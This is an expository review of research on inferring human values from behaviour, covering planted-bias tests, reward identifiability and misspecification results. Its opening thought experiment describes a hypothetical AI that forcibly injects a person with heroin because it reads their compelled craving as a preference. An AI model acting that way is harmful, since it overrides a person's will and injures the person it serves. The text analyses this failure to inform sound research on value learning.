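In all these environments the compulsion exists before the learner starts watching. Stuart Armstrong's post *Heroin model* (2016) describes an AI that can create a compulsion. The AI either forces heroin on a person or doesn't. The person then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. In the model, the person seeks heroin desperately if injected with it and avoids it moderately if left alone.

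The AI doesn't know this at first. It considers five simple utility functions, from a strong liking for heroin to a strong aversion, and 20 compound ones, in which the person's preference depends on whether the AI has injected them. The AI treats the true utility function as a fixed fact that it can't influence. It also assumes that the person is rational, so it expects someone who likes heroin to seek it and someone who dislikes it to avoid it.

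The designers have given the AI a rough idea that heroin is bad for people. It assigns a 45% probability to a strong aversion and 45% to a mild one. Even if the remaining 10% all went to a strong liking, Armstrong calculates, leaving the person alone would have an expected utility of

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

Forcing the heroin would have the opposite sign, so the AI leaves the person alone.

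Suppose the AI learns exactly how people react before it decides. Only one of its candidate utility functions would lead a rational person to behave this way. It combines a strong liking for heroin after an injection with a mild aversion to it without one. Under that function, forcing the heroin scores 2, because the person gets something they strongly like, and not forcing it scores 1, so the AI injects the person.

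Learning to predict the person better made the AI behave worse, which Armstrong blames on the assumption that the person is rational. If forced heroin overrides whatever the person wanted, an injected person will seek more of it under every utility function, so the AI should learn nothing about their preferences from seeing this. But the AI can't discover its mistake by observation, because a complicated enough utility function can make any behaviour look rational.

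A reader objected in the comments that the model leaves the AI's decision undefined. The AI could subtract 1,000 from the person's utility whenever it has injected them. An injected person would still seek heroin and a person left alone would still avoid it, because the person never chooses whether to be injected. But forcing the heroin would now score −998 instead of 2, so the AI wouldn't do it. The behaviour fits both utility functions equally well, so the decision depends on which one the AI initially considered more likely.

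Armstrong replied that any comparison between utility functions needs a way to put them on a common scale, and that the same method might work for the two branches of a compound function. The reader suggested checking whether the person tries to cause or prevent the event that separates the branches. If they do neither, the AI should treat the branches as equally good. Armstrong added that he had first imagined the AI judging the size of a reward by how hard the person pursued it, so that a desperate search for heroin would suggest high utility after an injection. The reader asked why the search couldn't equally suggest that going without heroin had become terrible. Armstrong agreed that this was a good point.

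The objection shows that an AI of this kind need not inject people. This is only slightly reassuring, because nothing in the AI's observations prevents it from doing so either. Skalse and Abate's theorems allow the same freedom.

A test environment could remove some of this freedom by giving the person a choice before the AI acts. Suppose the person would give up 1.5 units of value to lock the AI out. Being left alone is worth 1 to them, so being injected must be worth less than −0.5. The AI originally scored injection at 2, so it would have to subtract more than 2.5, and it would then leave them alone. This repeats the doorbell test, and it also depends on the person foreseeing what the drug would do.

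The case would be harder still if the injection also made the person glad to be addicted, since they would then be a willing addict by Frankfurt's definition. Frankfurt allowed that someone else could be responsible for whether a person has the will they want. So if the designer took second-order volitions as the right answer and consulted them after the injection, they would have to score the AI as correct.

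### Three voters and no true self

In the two-system models, system 2 is the part of the agent that counts, because the models give it authority. In the three-voter mind from the 2017 forum post, no part has authority. Each voter has its own ranking of the possible outcomes. If two of the three agree on the best available action, the agent takes it; otherwise, it picks at random. This resembles Frankfurt's wanton addict, who has conflicting desires and no preference about which of them wins.

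Suppose the voters rank three outcomes like this:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The agent chooses A over B because voters 1 and 3 prefer A, B over C because voters 1 and 2 prefer B, and C over A because voters 2 and 3 prefer C. Every pair has a clear winner, but the choices form a cycle. When all three options are available, each voter favours a different one, so the agent picks at random.

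No reward function can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. A Boltzmann learner trained on each pair equally often fits the choices best by giving all three the same reward. It then assigns equal probability to both options in every pair, although the agent's choice from each pair is completely predictable.

This agent has no single reward function for the learner to recover. The designer can still set a weaker test, which requires that the learner never choose an outcome when all three voters rank another available outcome higher. An assistant that simply does what the agent chooses can fail even this test.

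Add an outcome D that every voter ranks just below A. Voter 1 now has the order A, D, B, C, voter 2 has B, C, A, D, and voter 3 has C, A, D, B. An assistant starts with A and offers the agent a series of swaps:

1. C for A, which voters 2 and 3 accept.
2. B for C, which voters 1 and 2 accept.
3. D for B, which voters 1 and 3 accept.

A majority of the three voters approved each swap, but the agent has ended up with D, which all three like less than the A it started with. A Boltzmann learner that had seen all six pairs equally often would give A and C the same reward, about 1.1 units above B and D, so it would never swap A for D.

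The weaker answer key can detect the assistant that follows every vote, but it doesn't specify which of A, B and C to choose. An assistant that ignored the agent and picked one of those three at random would get full marks.

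## How have learners scored on simulated biased agents?

Peysakhovich's experiment with the doughnut and the kale used two kinds of agent on one grid. In 2019, Shah and colleagues ran a much broader test on thousands of random 14-by-14 grids. They built six agents: optimal, naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident and underconfident. The naive and sophisticated agents discount hyperbolically, and the myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead. The overconfident agent overestimates the probability of a move's most likely result, and the underconfident agent underestimates it. Each agent also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann rule, making twelve agents in all.

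The aim was to test whether a learner could infer an agent's planner from data, so that nobody would have to guess the agent's bias.

### Learning the planner

Mindermann and Armstrong's proof rules this out unless the learner makes some assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans the same way on every similar grid, which lets a learner combine evidence from thousands of them. They call this a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different tasks. They also needed to rule out absurd planners, such as one that tries to get as little reward as possible, and tried two ways of doing so.

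Both of their learners use a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a reward for each square, and outputs a probability for each move. To learn how the agent plans, the learner can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its moves match the agent's. It can also estimate what the agent wants by holding the network fixed and adjusting the rewards to get the same match.

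The learner with known rewards receives an agent's actions on 8,000 grids and the planted rewards for 7,000 of them. It fits the planner to those 7,000, then uses the planner to infer the rewards on the other 1,000.

The learner without known rewards gets the same 8,000 grids and assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent on 7,000 other grids. It then uses the trained network as its planner to infer a first set of rewards, and afterward adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

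For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate an optimal agent or a Boltzmann-rational one, and inferred rewards without adapting the planner to the observed agent. The scores are shares of the achievable reward, averaged over ten runs. The rows that group agents by noise are averages of the paper's figures for individual agents.

| Agents | Assumes optimal | Assumes Boltzmann | Learns planner, with known rewards | Learns planner, without known rewards |
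|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Six without noise | 86.6% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| Six with noise | 47.4% | 84.8% | 92.5% | 85.8% |
| Noisy naive | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 77.0% |

Across all twelve agents, learning the planner was better than assuming one, but the biases account for less of this advantage than the averages suggest. When the agents weren't noisy, a learner that wrongly assumed they were optimal did as well as one that had seen the rewards of 7,000 grids. Noise made it do much worse, and it earned just 8.5% on an agent with no other flaw, presumably because it had to treat every stray step as deliberate.

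The noisy hyperbolic discounters give the best evidence that learning a bias can help. Given thousands of examples with known rewards, the learner earned over 20 points more on these agents than a learner that assumed Boltzmann choice. Without known rewards, the two learners did about equally well. So the gain depended on examples with known rewards, which nobody could provide for real smokers.

Shah and colleagues then measured how much reward was lost by using a neural network. They replaced it with an exact planning calculation that assumes a nearly optimal agent. When the agent was optimal, the exact calculation earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the learner with known rewards and 88.5% for the one without. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for the latter, but its table lists that figure for a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn.) Using the network lowered the score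 by about ten points, roughly the amount gained by learning the planner instead of assuming Boltzmann choice.

The exact calculation also scored 96.1% on the naive agent and 97.5% on the overconfident one, although its assumption was wrong for both. Neither learned planner did as well on those agents. The exact calculation's high scores are partly due to the grids, where these agents probably still reached the best square. When noise was added to the overconfident agent, the exact calculation scored only 8.7%.

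Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases from data would need better neural planners. Their network was small and dates from 2019, so the ten-point loss is weak evidence of how much a current one would lose. The need for known rewards is more likely to remain, because it comes from the problem rather than the network.

### Good predictions, wrong values

With its initial training on an optimal agent, the learner without known rewards predicted 63.6% of an optimal agent's moves and earned 88.5% of the achievable reward. When it started from scratch, without that training, it predicted more of the moves, 72.4%, but earned only 2.6% of the reward.

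For all twelve agents, starting from scratch improved the predictions, and planning with the inferred rewards earned 2.6%, with the same margin of error each time. This suggests that the planning led to much the same behaviour whichever agent the learner had watched.

The rewards only had to work with the planner trained alongside them, but the score depended on a perfect planner, which maximized those rewards exactly as given.

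The tied moves that Shah and colleagues warn about account for part of the gap. If the target is three squares up and three to the right, a learner that knows the target but guesses randomly between "up" and "right" will be correct half the time, while one that has learned that the agent always goes up first will be correct every time. Knowing that habit improves the predictions but gives no information about what the agent wants. But ties can't explain why a learner that predicted nearly three quarters of the moves earned almost no reward.

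Habits of this kind help when the learner only has to pick a goal from a list. Elhadad and colleagues gave one to a simulated walker with two possible destinations. The walker always set out north for one and east for the other, even though an equally short route to the first began by going east. Given 20% to 40% of a walk, their learners identified the destination correctly every time. A method that had worked out its own optimal routes did no better than chance.

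But these learners also trained on labelled answers, since each walk was marked with its destination. And a person's destination doesn't show how much they want to get there or what they would give up for it. In separate tests, Elhadad and colleagues added needless turns and random errors to the walks instead of a preferred route. The learners' advantage over the older method on the grid was then usually smaller.

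Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had to use a different score for people than for simulated agents. ("Hyperbolic" refers to the geometry the method uses to measure how far a place is from the agent's ideal, not to hyperbolic discounting.) Their simulated agents chose 30% of actions at random but had no planted bias. Since they knew the planted rewards, they could measure how much reward a learner's policy lost. They then applied the method to the paths of 26 visitors to a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles. Nobody knew what the visitors wanted, so they measured how far the predicted paths were from the real ones. Their method did best on both scores, but the results of Shah and colleagues show that predicting behavior accurately doesn't guarantee a policy that loses little reward.

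### When a bias tells the learner more

The learner with known rewards earned 98.5% on noisy naive agents but only 86.9% on optimal ones, which seems backwards. A possible explanation from Chan and colleagues is that a biased agent's behaviour can reveal more about its rewards than a rational agent's does.

The tests used 20 random MDPs with 64 candidate reward functions each, and the learner observed agents for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The tests used exact posterior probabilities, so a poor neural planner couldn't distort the results. The learner was given the agent's planner. With 30 steps, every kind of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner assigned the true rewards a higher probability than it did after observing a rational agent.

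The best results came from strong optimism, followed by the illusion-of-control formula with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. With n = 0.1, an agent treats an 80% chance as about 53%, so it believes it has very little control, despite the formula's name. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength for each bias after seeing the results. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

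They explain the effect using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(rewards; policy) = H(rewards) − H(rewards | policy)

H(rewards) is the learner's uncertainty before any observations, which equals the natural logarithm of N for N equally likely candidate rewards. H(rewards | policy) is the average uncertainty left given the agent's whole policy. The mutual information is 0 if every candidate leads to the same policy, and it equals H(rewards) if each leads to a different one, because the policy then removes all the uncertainty.

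Suppose a café is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 to someone, and staying at home is worth 0. A rational person always goes to the café, so their choices reveal nothing about which of the four values is right. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 goes 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, depending on the value. Each value gives a different rate, so the mutual information between rate and value is ln 4, or about 1.39, the maximum for four values. Chan and colleagues use an example like this to prove that noisy behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than rational behaviour.

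The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact probabilities, but in practice it sees only individual choices. It would need to see around 200 of them to be reasonably sure whether the café was worth 3 or 4.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on noise to make rewards identifiable, so it excludes experts who never vary their choices. It shows that a learner who assumes the wrong noise level gets only the scale of the rewards wrong. If the café-goer has β = 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner will double every reward, which doesn't change the best plan. The paper's other "misspecified" experts are slightly mistaken about the goal. None of its experts has a systematic bias like myopia, which can change the best plan.

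Systematic biases can be informative even without noise. On a 5-by-5 grid with dangerous holes, Chan and colleagues placed a large reward, worth 4, behind a hole and a smaller one nearby. The rational agent went around the hole to the large reward whether the small one was worth 0 or 1. An agent that planned five steps ahead went for the small reward only when it was worth 1, so its choice revealed that reward's value.

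Their driving test shows the same effect. A driver wants to keep up speed but also move into the right-hand lane, which contains two slower cars. The learner starts with four equally likely candidates for how much the driver cares about speed, so its initial log loss is 1.39. Each driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner knows which.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
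|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge between the two cars however much they care about speed, so the learner finds out almost nothing. Drivers who plan three or five steps ahead also merge, unless they care enough about speed to leave the road and overtake the car in front. The figures fit a count of how many of the four candidates lead to overtaking. If two do, seeing what the driver does removes half of the candidates, for a gain of ln 2, or 0.693. If only one does, the average gain is 0.562.

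A second method, which returns a single reward function, also did better with short-sighted drivers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between its inferred rewards and the true ones was 0.999 for drivers planning three steps ahead and 0.350 for those planning seven. Chan and colleagues started the method's search at the true rewards, so with the seven-step drivers it moved away from the right answer. A closer match didn't always give a better plan. Plans based on the rewards inferred from three-step drivers earned 0.939 of the best possible return, while plans based on those from five-step drivers earned 0.981, even though the five-step rewards were a worse match.

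Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. That might work for stacking boxes, but it could be unsafe for driving, since the most informative simulated drivers in their experiments went off the road.

### Almost the right planner

All these gains require the learner to know the agent's planner. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume Boltzmann choice with β = 10 instead, the loss was much larger than any difference between the biases, and the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the agent.

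In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, such as steep discounting when the agent really stops planning after a few steps. But a rough model mainly protects the learner from the worst mistakes, and the learner still needs a precise model to learn more from a biased agent than from a rational one.

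These results seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose Boltzmann learner did fairly well, earning 79.7% of the reward. Much of the difference probably comes from how the learners were scored. Log loss heavily penalises a learner that is confident and wrong, while the share of reward earned is unaffected by mistakes if the learner still ranks the best square highest. In addition, half of Shah and colleagues' agents really were noisy, so the Boltzmann learner's assumption of noise was partly true. Their learners also saw complete policies on thousands of grids, whereas Chan and colleagues' saw at most 30 steps.

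### Planted biases since 2025

Recent experiments with planted biases mostly give the learner extra help. Banerjee and colleagues gave it the rewards and used it to infer the bias. They simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid, each with its own tendency to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Their method recovered the tendencies for ice and cones well from 125 drives per driver, but was less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the drive, so even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars usually pays attention when one is in the way. If that holds for people, the most dangerous lapses of attention may be the hardest to infer from ordinary driving.

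They also tested whether standard IRL could explain inattention as a preference. They gave the IRL method the true rewards of a driver that tended to ignore ice, then let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and discounting. The best imitation it found was noisier than the original driver and sometimes missed the goal. It also mostly avoided one of two icy patches, while the original driver crossed both about equally often. In this case, the poor predictions were a sign that the learner had the wrong planner, though accurate predictions would not have been enough to confirm the planner.

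*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tests a learner on simulated agents with incomplete knowledge of their environment, a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that can serve as shortcuts. In one test, each agent knows about a different portal and plans as if the other 19 didn't exist. The learner is given a limit on how far each agent falls short of the best possible behaviour. It discards any reward function under which some agent would have exceeded that limit, and chooses from those that remain.

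The score measures how far the truly best route falls short under the inferred rewards, so 0 is ideal. As the number of walkers rose from one to twenty, the learner's score improved from 0.389 to 0.043, while the score of a standard method that assumes noisy rationality improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. The standard method tends to assign high rewards to places that walkers visit often, and every new walker still took the long way round nearly everywhere.

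A learner that rated every action equally good would get a perfect 0 on this score, since no route would fall short of any other. Kim and colleagues avoid this by choosing the reward function that most favours the walkers over a much worse policy, such as moving at random. The method also requires a rough estimate of how badly each person is doing. If nobody has one, they suggest treating the limits as adjustable settings.

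They ran a similar test with a language model, using five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. Their method ranked a fully correct answer above a slightly wrong one 70% of the time on average, against 32% for the standard method. Choosing at random would have scored 50%.

Other learners can ask for more evidence. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, simulated people showing a robot arm how to carry coffee across a table. The demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational, but with a separate β for each thing they care about:

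P(path) ∝ exp( sum over features of β × weight × amount of the feature )

If β is 0 for the distance to a laptop, the demonstrator ignores the laptop however much they care about it. This planted noise affects only some of the demonstrator's values. The learner can't infer from the demonstrations whether the demonstrator is indifferent to the laptop or just wasn't attending to it, because only the product of β and the weight affects the path.

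The robot looks for features that vary widely across ten demonstrations, says which one it is unsure about, and asks for up to five more demonstrations. In simulation, this generally recovered the rewards faster than asking about features at random. Merker and colleagues also tried it with 12 people, whom they told to care about four things, including the laptop, in effect assigning their values. Demonstrations that followed an explanation improved the robot's score by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while those without an explanation lowered it slightly.

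Horter and colleagues planted biases in the choices used to train a language model. For each question they paired a correct answer with one that reflects a known bias, and by default marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A second language model estimates the probability D that each choice reflects a bias, and the learner sets

β = logistic( k × (c − D) )

where c is a threshold and k sets how sharply β changes around it. With k = 10 and c = 0.5, a choice that is 80% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.05, and one that is 20% likely gets 0.95.

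Suppose all four choices concern the same pair of answers, and three of them favour the biased one. The correct answer will rank higher only if the β for the one choice favouring it is more than three times the β for each of the others. In Horter and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way chose the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained as usual. But the researchers chose k and c using questions with known answers, and used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the second model's judgements. The smoker's case has no known answers, so the second model would have to judge without them whether smoking was a mistake.

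In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether a learner could detect that someone is biased. Their simulated user plays slot machines and learns from the results. In one version, the user counts every win correctly but also counts a quarter of losses as wins. A machine that pays out 40% of the time then seems to pay out 55% of the time, and one that pays out 60% seems to pay out 70%. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased person playing machines that actually pay out 55% and 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the learner sees only which machines the user plays, no method can reliably do better than guessing at telling these two users apart. The better machine still looks better under this bias, but the order would reverse if the user counted a larger share of losses than of wins as wins.

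They also model confirmation bias, in which users discount losses more heavily the more they trust a machine. Such a user can keep playing an inferior machine forever. The learner exposes the bias by making the user play a trusted machine many times and rigging every play to lose. An unbiased user then gives up on the machine, while the biased user keeps playing it.

This test works only if the user already trusts the machine enough and the learner can rig the results. It also can't detect the bias of a user who overlooks half of their wins but never mistakes a loss for a win, because that user sees the rigged losses exactly as an unbiased user would. It is still unknown whether a learner could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

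## Does passing the test show more than agreement with the designer's assumptions?

The learners with the best scores so far were either given the agent's planner or inferred it from thousands of examples with known rewards. Mindermann and Armstrong explain why a learner needs so much help. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), in which the planner p turns the reward function R into a policy. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They suppose the learner knows the person's whole policy, and so can predict everything the person will do, and ask what it can conclude about R.

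A value learner can't infer an agent's reward function from its policy alone, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the same policy. A simulated smoker with this kind of planner would light up on nine evenings out of ten whether they loved cigarettes, hated them or cared only about stamps.

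A learner can resolve much of the ordinary ambiguity in IRL by watching a rational agent in many different environments. That doesn't help here, because the unknown planner can distort the agent's choices in every environment. Mindermann and Armstrong also use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. The machine can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

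### Why simple explanations don't help

A planner that ignores what the person wants seems a silly explanation, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to get rid of it. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Three degenerate pairs do very well by this measure:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
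|---|---|---|
| Always outputs the person's policy | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and smokes anyway |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Always does what they least want |

Each of the three pairs consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy, because running p on R produces the policy. So all three are close to the minimum length.

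A believable account of a person is probably longer than a description of their policy, because it includes information that isn't in the policy, such as how far each choice fell short of the best one. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how much of each offer came from the digits, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that believable accounts are longer, partly because people disagree about which choices are rational.

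They have a more direct argument about the sign of the rewards. For any planner p, define the reversed planner −p by

−p(R) = p(−R)

Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R). Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

All of this depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the one-character program "0" outputs the right pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. The lengths of the shortest programs for a pair in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign or finding the largest number are short. This restriction seems fair, because a language that made the right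 pair short would need built-in human judgements about wants and biases, which the preference for simplicity was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Adding the reversed agents to a test

For every agent (p, R) in a set of tests, a designer could add the agent (−p, −R). The short-sighted smoker, for example, counts a cigarette's +2 tonight but only a third of its later −3, so smoking scores +1 and beats the walk, which scores 0. For the reversed smoker, a cigarette is worth −2 tonight and +3 later, so smoking scores −2 + 1 = −1. This smoker picks the option with the lowest score, so they smoke too. But counted in full, smoking is worth −1 to the short-sighted smoker and +1 to the reversed one.

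The designer can't separate the two smokers by changing the world, as with the matched pair in the corridor, because both would accept the locked box in the morning and would make the same choice as each other in any other situation.

A learner that sees only behaviour must give the same answer for an original agent and its reversed version, so it is right about at most one of them. If it gets the direction of preference right for 95% of the original agents, it gets it right for only 5% of the reversed ones, and its average is 50%, the same as random guessing. If it divides its probability between R and −R, its average log loss over the two agents is at least 0.69, which is the loss from giving each a probability of one half.

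A learner can therefore score higher only if the designer left out the reversed agents. The designer has a good reason to leave them out, since nobody seems to go through life pursuing what they like least. But the designer can't have learned this from behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call it a normative assumption, and compare their result to Hume's argument that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is".

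Partly reversed planners are harder to dismiss. A planner might work normally except that it reverses the sign of anything to do with cigarettes. Someone with this planner who hates smoking will act just like someone with an ordinary planner who loves it, and will also refuse the locked box. This person resembles an addict whose compulsion governs every decision about quitting. The compelled agent in the doorbell example was easier to understand because it could still plan when the bell wasn't ringing, and would pay to avoid the dealer. If a designer includes only addicts who are sometimes free of their compulsion, the test won't show how a learner would treat an addict who never is.

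A test can favor some answers even when its planted rewards are chosen at random. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that drawing every reward uniformly from the same range makes some policies optimal more often than others. For example, if there is one café to the agent's left and two to its right, the best café will be on the right two times in three, so a learner that always answered "right" would look fairly competent.

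### When the learner and the agent share a planner

In fields such as acoustics, researchers try to infer a hidden object from the waves it reflects. They call it an "inverse crime" to test a method on data simulated with the method's own model. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) traces the phrase to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who warn that such a test is trivial. If the model of how waves scatter is slightly wrong, the simulated data contain the same mistake, so the test won't reveal it. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) warns that an inverse crime may artificially lower the measured error.

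Many tests of value learners simulate behavior with the same model that the learner assumes. Marklund and Van Roy's simulated people chose by the learner's assumed formula, and in most of Chan and colleagues' experiments the learner had the agent's planner. There can be good reasons for this, such as isolating the effect of a bias. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a guide to imaging the electrical conductivity inside an object, treats recovery with a shared model as a natural first test, since a program that fails it has a fault. For later tests, it recommends simulating the data with an independent model.

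Wirgin argues that the inverse crime can also be useful. In one example, someone uses a reflected wave and an exactly correct model to locate a flat mirror, but infinitely many positions fit the data because moving the mirror by half a wavelength leaves the reflection unchanged. A second measurement at another frequency can rule out the false positions. Similarly, even a learner with the right planner can't tell apart the two naive gym-goers with different rewards. So when a learner fails despite sharing the agent's planner, the failure may reveal a real gap in the evidence. Passing shows only that the behaviour contains enough information for a learner that already has the right planner.

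Wirgin also objects to Colton and Kress's demand that the two models have "no connection". If the data come from a curve and the method assumes a straight line, the answer will be wrong by an amount that depends on the curvature, however well the method works. Similarly, a value learner can fail on an unfamiliar planner because that planner is too different from any the learner allows for.

### Recovery checks in psychology

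Psychologists who fit mathematical models to people's choices face the same problem, and they test their methods on simulated participants. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) advises researchers to do this before they analyse real data.

In a parameter recovery check, the researcher simulates participants with known parameter values, fits the same model to their choices, and compares the estimates with the known values. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports such a check on 200 simulated data sets, in which the estimated and true learning rates correlated at 0.948. This shows that the experiment could measure people's learning rates if people learned as the model assumes.

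*Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses on the Implicit Association Test* compares parameter recovery to a check of a questionnaire's internal consistency. The comparison is apt because a questionnaire can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. The paper's "ground truth" is a set of parameter values that the same model had estimated from real participants' data.

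A model recovery check tests whether a researcher can tell several models apart. The researcher simulates data from each model, fits every model to each data set, and counts how often the model that generated the data fits best. In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, the generating model fit best in 104 of 120 data sets for one model and 101 of 120 for the other.

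Wilson and Collins use the example of someone who plays two slot machines 1,000 times. One of their models learns how well each machine pays, while another tends to repeat its recent choices. Model recovery could show whether 1,000 plays are enough to distinguish the habit from the learning, a distinction that also matters for a smoker. But it covers only the models on the researcher's list. Wilson and Collins insist that the rival models should not be straw men. If the list included both a planner and its reverse, and the rewards were unknown, model recovery could do no better than chance at telling them apart, however many plays it used. This problem doesn't arise in their example because they assume that a payout is a reward.

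### How wrong can the planner be?

No planner that a researcher writes will match a person exactly, so a learner has to tolerate some misspecification. In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner can be slightly wrong about behaviour but very wrong about values. In their example, someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly, and could easily be more accurate than one that identifies the goal but makes a few small errors about the plan.

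Another simulated agent was a woman who had nine days to write a paper and put it off until the last day. After she had waited six days, a learner that assumed she was rational apart from noise had become very confident that she didn't care about the paper. When she wrote it, this learner inferred that her behaviour was mostly noise and returned to roughly its initial estimate of how much she cared. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

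Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a learner with a nearly correct model of how a person plans can still infer badly wrong rewards. They prove that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering a car, for any data set there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the learner's model, but whose rewards differ from the inferred ones by a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

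Hong and colleagues construct such a person by adding a quirk that applies only to the exact actions in the data. Suppose a driver turns the wheel by 12.3 degrees, and drivers with one unusual goal strongly prefer exactly that angle. The quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour because it affects such a narrow range of angles, but this one turn is strong evidence of the unusual goal. A learner that doesn't know about the quirk will miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider this unlikely in practice.

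Their good news needs an extra assumption, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate will never make them switch to vanilla. They then prove that

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. With c = 2 and a divergence of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.1, and halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

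Their experiments are consistent with this. On small grids and in Lunar Lander, the error in the inferred rewards rose gradually as the simulated biases grew. They also trained a program to imitate 10 human players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The learner's estimate of the reward improved as its model got closer to this imitation. But the unknown reward in these tests was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the proof assumes that the data are enough to identify one reward function.

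Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. They suppose that the learner has unlimited data and ask which mistakes about the planner it can survive:

- A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice will find the right best policy as long as the agent's most frequent action in every state is the best one. The agent's other errors can follow any pattern.
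- If the learner also has to rank all the other policies correctly, it can be wrong only about the noise level β.
- A learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no guarantee under any kind of misspecification.
- With any of these assumptions, a learner that has the wrong discount factor or the wrong idea of what actions do may find the wrong best policy.

In their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that, contrary to their expectation, a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct result. They measure error on a scale from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1. The error is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5, however close the assumed discount factor is to the real one, unless actions make no difference to what happens next.

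For example, suppose someone mildly dislikes cigarettes, so that smoking one is worth −0.5 to them tonight and has no later effect. Their real discount factor is 0.90 per day, but the learner assumes 0.91. The learner correctly infers from how rarely they smoke that a cigarette has a total value of −0.5. But it could explain that total by a reward of +90.5 tonight and −100 tomorrow, since 90.5 − 0.91 × 100 = −0.5. With the real discount factor, those rewards add up to 90.5 − 90 = +0.5, so a machine that planned with them would offer the person a cigarette.

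The example works because two enormous rewards almost cancel, which a sensible learner would consider improbable from the start. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one isn't excluded. Hong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that only one reward function fits. That assumption is the main reason the two pairs of results look so different, and they don't contradict each other.

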